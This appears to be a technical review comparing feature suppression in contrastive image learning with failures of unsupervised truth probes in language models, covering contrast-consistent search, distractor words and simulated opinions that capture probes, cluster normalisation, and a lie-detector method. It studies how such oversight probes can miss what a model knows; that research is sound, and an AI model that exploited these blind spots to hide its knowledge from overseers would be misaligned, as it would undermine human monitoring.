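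The encoder suppresses features relative to the list if any of these errors is above zero. This definition specifies exactly which features matter, and it also applies to correlated features. It is much broader than Robinson and colleagues' definition. For example, the earlier two-feature encoder gave every combination of colour and shape its own point on a circle. It distinguishes shape under their definition but suppresses it under this one, because no linear readout can recover shape exactly. Almost any real network would also leave some error on a realistic list, so the size of the error is more informative than whether it is zero.

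Their training method treats each image in a batch as its own class, with its two views as the members. Let $\Sigma_B$ be the covariance of the embeddings between images and $\Sigma_W$ the covariance between the views of one image. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \operatorname{tr}\big((\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\Sigma_B\big)$$

where the small constant λ keeps the inverse stable. With a single output, the trace is roughly the variance between images divided by the variance between views. With several outputs, it adds up such ratios over different directions.

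Wu and colleagues prove that if any encoder with d uncorrelated outputs of equal variance achieves the best possible score, a linear readout can exactly recover the d features that correlate most strongly between two views of an image. The proof assumes that the encoder can represent these features and that they are clearly more stable than all others.

The guarantee therefore covers the features that augmentation changes least, whether or not they are useful. In RandBit, k added bits have $2^k-1$ uncorrelated functions that are identical in both views. Ten bits give 1,023 of these functions, enough to fill a typical embedding without using the photograph. Five bits give only 31, so an embedding with more than 31 dimensions would have room for other features.

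In the simulation, inputs have two useful coordinates, which trace a curve for each of two classes, and sixteen coordinates of pure noise. Augmentation adds a little more noise to every coordinate. A classifier that used the five nearest training examples scored 58.0% on SimCLR's embeddings and 85.3% on the new method's. Guessing would give 50%. These figures come from a single run.

The simulation is hard to reconcile with the view that training favors features with high variance. By a rough calculation from the published formulas, the useful coordinates have variances of about 140 and 60, compared with 5 for each noise coordinate, yet SimCLR did little better than chance. This may be because the sixteen noise coordinates together identify an input more precisely than the two useful ones. The new method may do better because its score is higher for coordinates that are stable under augmentation,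 and the useful coordinates are also the most stable.

Wu and colleagues then pretrained encoders on images of white blood cells and fine-tuned them on data from 82 patients to recognise acute promyelocytic leukaemia. The new method classified 18 of 24 test patients correctly, compared with 17 for VICReg and 16 for SimCLR. Differences this small could easily be chance. The experiment also doesn't identify a feature that SimCLR had suppressed, so it offers little evidence about the cause, even if the method is better for diagnosis.

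### When nobody knows which feature is missing

The remedies differ in how much a researcher has to know before training. The table gives the most informative result for each, with accuracies in per cent.

| Remedy | What it needs in advance | Evidence | Cause it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower temperature or harder negatives | Labels to choose the setting | Shape 44 → 81 from τ = 0.5 to 0.25, but 66 at τ = 0.1 | The loss, through the weight on each negative |
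| Implicit feature modification | Size of the shift | Shape 81 → 99, but CIFAR-10 objects 29 → 11 | Saturation of the loss |
| Predicting the input | That the feature affects many pixels | Digits 15.7 → 88.3, backgrounds 48.5 → 46.5 | The loss, which doesn't require every shared feature |
| Multistage training | Numbers of clusters and stages | CIFAR-10 objects 29 → 87, digits kept | Competition between features |
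| Joint loss | Labels for the missing feature | MNIST digits 61.2 → 79.4 | The loss, which is indifferent between features |
| Fisher contrastive learning | Augmentations that leave useful features most stable | 58.0 → 85.3 in one simulated run | The augmentations, but only weakly |

The joint loss helps little if nobody knows which features the model is missing, because someone has to label them. Better augmentations have a similar limitation, since an engineer has to know which feature to disrupt. Larger embeddings don't require this knowledge, but they help only if the easy features don't take up all the added outputs.

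Predicting the input and training in stages are the best candidates when the suppressed feature is unknown. They recovered digits and objects that ordinary training had almost entirely lost, without using labels for those features. Prediction can miss a small object because it hardly affects the total error. Multistage training doesn't depend on how many pixels a feature covers, but it needs clusters that match the dominant feature, and several rounds of training if that feature has many values.

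Even these results relied on some knowledge of the answer, because Zhang and colleagues chose the best of three temperatures for each method. With multistage training on Trifeature, shape readout accuracy was 100% at τ = 0.1 but only 75% at τ = 0.5. A researcher without shape labels wouldn't know which setting to prefer.

Multistage training partly gets around this, because a person can look at which images each encoder treats as similar. On Trifeature, Zhang and colleagues retrieved the three images closest to an anchor at every stage. The matches shared the anchor's colour in the first stage, its texture in the second and its shape in the third. Someone who hadn't thought to test for shape could have noticed it in the third-stage matches, although a feature that people can't easily see would remain hidden.

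## What this implies for unsupervised probes of truth in language models

Researchers also look for features in language models without using labels, and truth is one of the features they most want to find. Language models learn mainly by predicting text, some of which is false, so a model may output a common misconception even when its activations, the numbers its layers compute, contain the right answer. A truth probe is a small classifier meant to extract that answer from the activations. Researchers can train one with labels if they know the answers, but it would be most useful where they don't.

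### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed training a truth probe without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), leaves the language model unchanged and has four steps:

1. Write each yes–no question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The two texts form a contrast pair, and exactly one of them is true.
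2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations at the end of each.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Without this normalisation, the probe could reach a very low loss just by reading which word came last.
4. Train a linear probe that turns the normalised activations $\tilde\phi(x)$ into a probability, $p(x)=\sigma(\theta^{\top}\tilde\phi(x)+b)$. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1.

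For a pair $x^{+}$ ("Yes") and $x^{-}$ ("No"), the loss is

$$\ell = \big[p(x^{+})-(1-p(x^{-}))\big]^2+\min\{p(x^{+}),\,p(x^{-})\}^2$$

The first term penalizes inconsistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term rewards confidence. Without it, a probe could output 0.5 for every text and have zero loss.

Suppose the "Yes" texts average 5.0 along the probe's direction and the "No" texts average 1.0, and the "Yes" and "No" texts about cats are at 7.2 and −0.4. Subtracting each group's average leaves 2.2 and −1.4, which the sigmoid (with b = 0) turns into 0.90 and 0.20. The consistency term is (0.90 − 0.80)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.20² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. The average of 0.90 and 1 − 0.20 is 0.85, so the final answer is "Yes".

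Reversing the sign of θ gives probabilities of 0.10 and 0.80 and the answer "No". The loss is 0.02, so in this case the reversed probe does slightly better under the original formula. The loss therefore can't determine which end of the direction means "true". In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues chose whichever end gave the higher accuracy, though they also describe a way to choose without labels.

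"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six models and ten datasets. Excluding one model that had been trained on most of the datasets, average accuracy was 71.2% for CCS, 67.2% for the models' own answers, and 83.7% for a linear readout trained with labels. When wrongly answered questions were placed before the real one, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

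Burns and colleagues argued that the method works because few other features in a language model are consistent in the way truth is. But they also tried a simpler method that ignores consistency. This "PCA probe" takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and uses the direction in which these differences vary most (their first principal component). It reached 70.1%, which suggests that truth was simply a prominent feature in these datasets.

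### Any binary feature can minimise the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that consistency doesn't single out truth. Take any feature h that gives each question a value of 0 or 1, such as whether the question mentions an animal. Define a probe by

$$p(x^{+})=h(q),\qquad p(x^{-})=1-h(q)$$

For every question, one probability is 1 and the other is 0. They add up to 1 and the smaller one is 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. The probe answers "Yes" exactly when the question mentions an animal.

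Their second theorem starts from any existing probe and any desired set of answers. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the desired one, the construction replaces each of the probe's two probabilities, p, with 1 − p. This leaves the loss unchanged if the confidence term is corrected to treat 0 and 1 alike.

The first theorem resembles Robinson and colleagues' Proposition 1, which shows that encoders can reach the same minimum loss whether they suppress a feature or keep it. Farquhar and colleagues instead compare their result with a 2019 finding by Locatello and colleagues that unsupervised learning seemingly can't identify disentangled representations, in which separate parts track separate factors in the data.

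Farquhar and colleagues need fewer assumptions than Robinson and colleagues because the CCS loss puts fewer conditions on a solution. A feature can minimise InfoNCE by itself only if it varies enough to spread the images over the sphere, whereas the CCS loss is computed separately for each question. Even a probe that answers "Yes" to every question has zero loss, and only the normalisation prevents a linear probe from doing this. The second theorem is closer to Saunshi and colleagues' argument that one can shuffle an encoder's outputs between inputs without raising the loss.

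All these proofs apply to functions that training may never find. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe may be unable to compute a given h from the activations, and that gradient descent may not find h even if the probe can compute it. Their experiments test what probes learn in practice.

### Inserted words and stated opinions

Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS, the PCA probe and K-means clustering on the language models Chinchilla-70B, T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. They used 50 random seeds for each method.

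In one experiment, the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Half of the contrast pairs, chosen at random, had "Banana" added to the end of both texts, and the other half had "Shed". CCS, the PCA probe and K-means all scored about 50% on the reviews with Chinchilla, no better than guessing. The PCA probe and K-means separated the pairs by the added word. CCS varied between random seeds, and many of its probes identified the word with 100% accuracy.

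Farquhar and colleagues also tried a more natural distraction, in which the text stated that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. With Chinchilla, the methods mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. T5-FLAN-XXL was more resistant, and the text had to repeat her opinion several times to have a similar effect. They point out that the probes may have detected whether the answer at the end repeated the word in Alice's statement, rather than her opinion.

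In a third experiment, the prompts did not include Alice's opinion of the text in question. She sorted texts by topic and, according to the examples, always gave the wrong answer about companies because she disliked capitalism. With Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes reproduced her wrong answers about companies but were fairly accurate on other topics. The PCA probe and K-means stayed accurate, as did all the methods with T5-FLAN-XXL.

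The effect therefore depends on the model, the dataset and sometimes the seed. When Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" to the topic-sorting task, the PCA probe and K-means still found the topic in Chinchilla, because topic was the more prominent feature there.

### How an added word gets past normalisation

It isn't obvious how "Banana" can determine what a probe learns, because the word appears in both texts of a pair. A probe that detected only the word would give both texts the same probability, which would be inconsistent unless that probability was 0.5.

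Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain this by supposing that the model also represents combinations of features, such as the added word together with the answer. The numbers in this example are not theirs. Suppose that in some direction the texts ending in "positive" and "negative" have these values:

| Added word | Original values | After ordinary normalisation | After normalising each word separately |
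|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 3, −3 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Shed | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The averages over the whole dataset are 2 and −2. Subtracting them removes the average effect of the answer but leaves the difference between the two words. A probe along this direction outputs "positive" for Banana and "negative" for Shed. Its two probabilities always add up to 1, and increasing its weight can make it as confident as needed.

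Cluster normalisation, the remedy proposed by Laurito and colleagues, follows the last column without needing to know which words were added. It averages the two activations of each pair, clusters these averages, and normalises each cluster separately. The method clusters the averages because truth should push the two activations in opposite directions and cancel out, so the clustering should not remove it too.

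The table gives their accuracy on film reviews with the language model Mistral-7B, in per cent.

| Inserted feature | Probe | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Linear readout with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Random word | PCA | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Alice's opinion | PCA | 68 | 69 | 85 |

Cluster normalisation recovers much of the lost accuracy in three of the four cases. However, Laurito and colleagues found weaker evidence that probes learn the inserted feature than Farquhar and colleagues did. With Mistral-7B, most CCS probes did no better than chance on the reviews, but few learned Alice's opinion, so a probe can fail without having learned the inserted feature. Laurito and colleagues also could not reproduce the experiment on Alice's dislike of capitalism with any of the three models they tried.

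### What the two failures have in common

Three properties of captured probes have counterparts in feature suppression. Farquhar and colleagues argue for the first two in truth probes, but they do not make the comparison with images.

In both cases many solutions reach the same loss, so the loss can't determine which feature training finds. Inserted words, like the added channels in RandBit, introduce an easy feature unrelated to the one the researcher wants, but leave the wanted feature available to a classifier trained with labels.

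Salience then helps determine which solution is learned, and *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) gives direct evidence of how this happens in truth probes. Schouten and Bloem trained probes on Llama-2-7B with only one of the two terms of the CCS loss. Across five datasets, average accuracy ranged from 81% to 100% with the confidence term alone and from 60% to 70% with the consistency term alone. They also showed that the confidence term pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary most.

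This is close to Xue and colleagues' account of contrastive learning, in which high-variance features need smaller weights. To output a probability of 0.99, a probe needs a value of about 4.6 before the sigmoid. If normalised texts lie at 2 and −2 along one direction and at 0.5 and −0.5 along another, it needs a weight of 2.3 on the first or 9.2 on the second. Either direction could bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero if the weights could grow without limit, but a probe that starts with small weights will tend to reach confident answers along the first. Variance is also easier to interpret here than in photographs, because the probe is linear and its input doesn't change during training.

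The way pairs are constructed determines which features a method can learn. Contrastive learning rewards features that both views share, whereas CCS rewards features that differ between the two texts of a pair. Normalisation does much the same for a probe as colour distortion does for an encoder. Each removes a nuisance feature that researchers anticipated but can leave others in place.

Normalisation can also remove the feature we want. If every claim in the training data is correct, the affirming text is always the true one, so subtracting the averages should remove truth along with the wording. This resembles Robinson and colleagues' Proposition 2, in which an optimal encoder suppresses a feature that all the candidates share.

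Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this on solutions to school mathematics problems. Compared with training on balanced data, CCS and PCA probes did much worse when all the training solutions were correct, but about as well or better when all were incorrect. The same argument predicts failure in both cases, so it is at best incomplete.

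### Where the comparison breaks down

The main difference is that CCS never changes the language model. If a probe finds "Banana", information about the review is still in the activations. In Laurito and colleagues' experiment with random words, a linear readout trained with labels reached 94% on the same activations from which CCS got 53%. In MultiDigits, by contrast, even a readout trained with labels did badly on the small digit. Farquhar and colleagues also report that classifiers trained with labels did well, but they tested those classifiers on the data used to train them, so Laurito and colleagues' result is better evidence.

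A captured probe is therefore more like a bad choice of readout than like feature suppression. CLIP's failure to match captions with attributes is a closer precedent, because Koishigarina and colleagues could still recover those attributes from its image embeddings. A captured probe is also easier to correct, because researchers can train another probe on the same activations, whereas recovering a suppressed feature may require retraining the encoder.

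A CCS probe also has only one output. A SimCLR embedding has room for several features, so a theory has to explain why some are missing. The probe learns a single direction, and if that direction tracks Alice's opinion, the output can't separately track the sentiment of the review. Batch size and dimensional collapse do little to explain this limit.

Suppression could still occur earlier, when the language model itself is trained. Burns and colleagues assume that the model can evaluate a statement and does so while processing the text. If it doesn't, no probe can recover the result. None of these experiments shows suppression at this stage, and the labelled readouts show that it didn't happen for film reviews.

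Language models also raise a problem with no clear equivalent in the image experiments. Farquhar and colleagues expect powerful models to represent what other people believe, because this helps predict what those people write. A person's beliefs can be just as consistent as the truth. A better loss might exclude the "Banana" feature and still fail to separate the model's own knowledge from its representation of Alice's beliefs.

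The wording of the prompt may affect whose knowledge a probe finds. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Farquhar and colleagues got higher accuracy with Chinchilla by adding an instruction to interpret each question literally. Laurito and colleagues found a similar effect on another dataset, and cluster normalisation didn't reduce it. The literal instruction raised the PCA probe's accuracy from 66% to 79% under both kinds of normalisation.

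### Remedies that carry over

Remedies for feature suppression that aim to keep information in the encoder are of little use for truth probes. Predicting the input, for example, would not help a probe choose between features that the activations already contain. Remedies that change which feature is learned are more relevant, and researchers have tried several, though none of the papers on truth probes presents them as borrowed from contrastive learning.

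Cluster normalisation, like multistage training, finds a dominant grouping without labels and then makes it less useful. It presumably also works only if the clusters match the dominant feature.

Canavan and colleagues' results suggest that this isn't always the case. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one correct and one incorrect, and added that a professor favoured one of the two answers, chosen at random. Most of the methods they tested lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. CCS and PCA probes did not do appreciably better with cluster normalisation than with ordinary normalisation.

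The size of the loss depended on the distraction. Changing a solution's punctuation changed most methods' scores by less than five points, and changing its grammatical tense changed them by less than two. This resembles MultiDigits, where a larger competing digit did more damage. However, Canavan and colleagues infer each feature's salience from its effect and don't measure it separately.

They also found capture without inserting anything. They took political statements from a fact-checking website and asked in the prompt either whether a statement was left-wing or whether it was factually correct. When they asked about political leaning, all the methods followed it. When they asked about factual correctness, all the methods except combinations of PCA probes still agreed more with the political labels than with the factual ones. The model may not have known whether many of the statements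 were true, but that wouldn't explain why the methods followed political leaning instead.

Two further experiments by Canavan and colleagues have close parallels in contrastive learning:

- *Adding labels.* Much like Xue and colleagues' joint loss, one method combined the CCS loss with a supervised loss on an easy task, deciding which of two numbers is larger. The easy labels are meant to exclude irrelevant features without requiring answers to the hard questions.
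- *Keeping several features.* Much as multistage training joins several encoders, another method combined up to 256 PCA components or random probes, weighting them by how well they did on the easy task or by how far they agreed with one another.

Both sometimes helped, but neither was reliable. The second has a difficulty that multistage training avoids, because an encoder can keep every feature it finds. A truth probe has to give one answer, so it also needs a way to choose which candidate is truth. Farquhar and colleagues report that Burns suggested listing the few truth-like features a model has and then identifying the right one, but they doubt there would be only a few, given how many groups and people a language model has to imitate.

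Other researchers have changed the loss. Schouten and Bloem look for directions along which the activations for the two texts of a pair nearly cancel out, relative to how much activations vary along those directions. Their method matches the accuracy of CCS without depending on random seeds, and it shows when a dataset contains more than one contrasting feature. It wouldn't by itself exclude "Banana" in the earlier example, where the normalised values cancel exactly. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) also requires the probe to stay consistent when a statement's polarity is inverted. Farquhar and colleagues' objection applies to this method too, since a simulated person's beliefs could also meet the requirement.

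The same problem affects methods that don't train a probe. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes one that searches for labels that are coherent according to the model. In one test, the preferred poem in each pair was always the one that mentioned the sun, but the model was told only to judge which poem was better. The method did no better than random guessing. The model could presumably recognise the word "sun", but nothing in the task made that feature relevant.

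*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) instead compares the options within multiple-choice questions. For each question that the model answers correctly when it is being honest, the method subtracts the wrong options' average activations from those of the right option. It averages these differences over questions to get a direction, then uses that direction to score the options of new questions. The paper presents the comparison within each question as an answer to Farquhar and colleagues' concern about salient features.

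Comparing options within a question cancels anything the options all share, such as an added word, but not a character's preference for one option. If that preference is unrelated to the right answer, averaging over many questions should still remove most of its effect, because the labels identify the right option each time. Without labels, as Canavan and colleagues warn, a probe could follow the wrong feature and nobody would notice until it caused serious harm.
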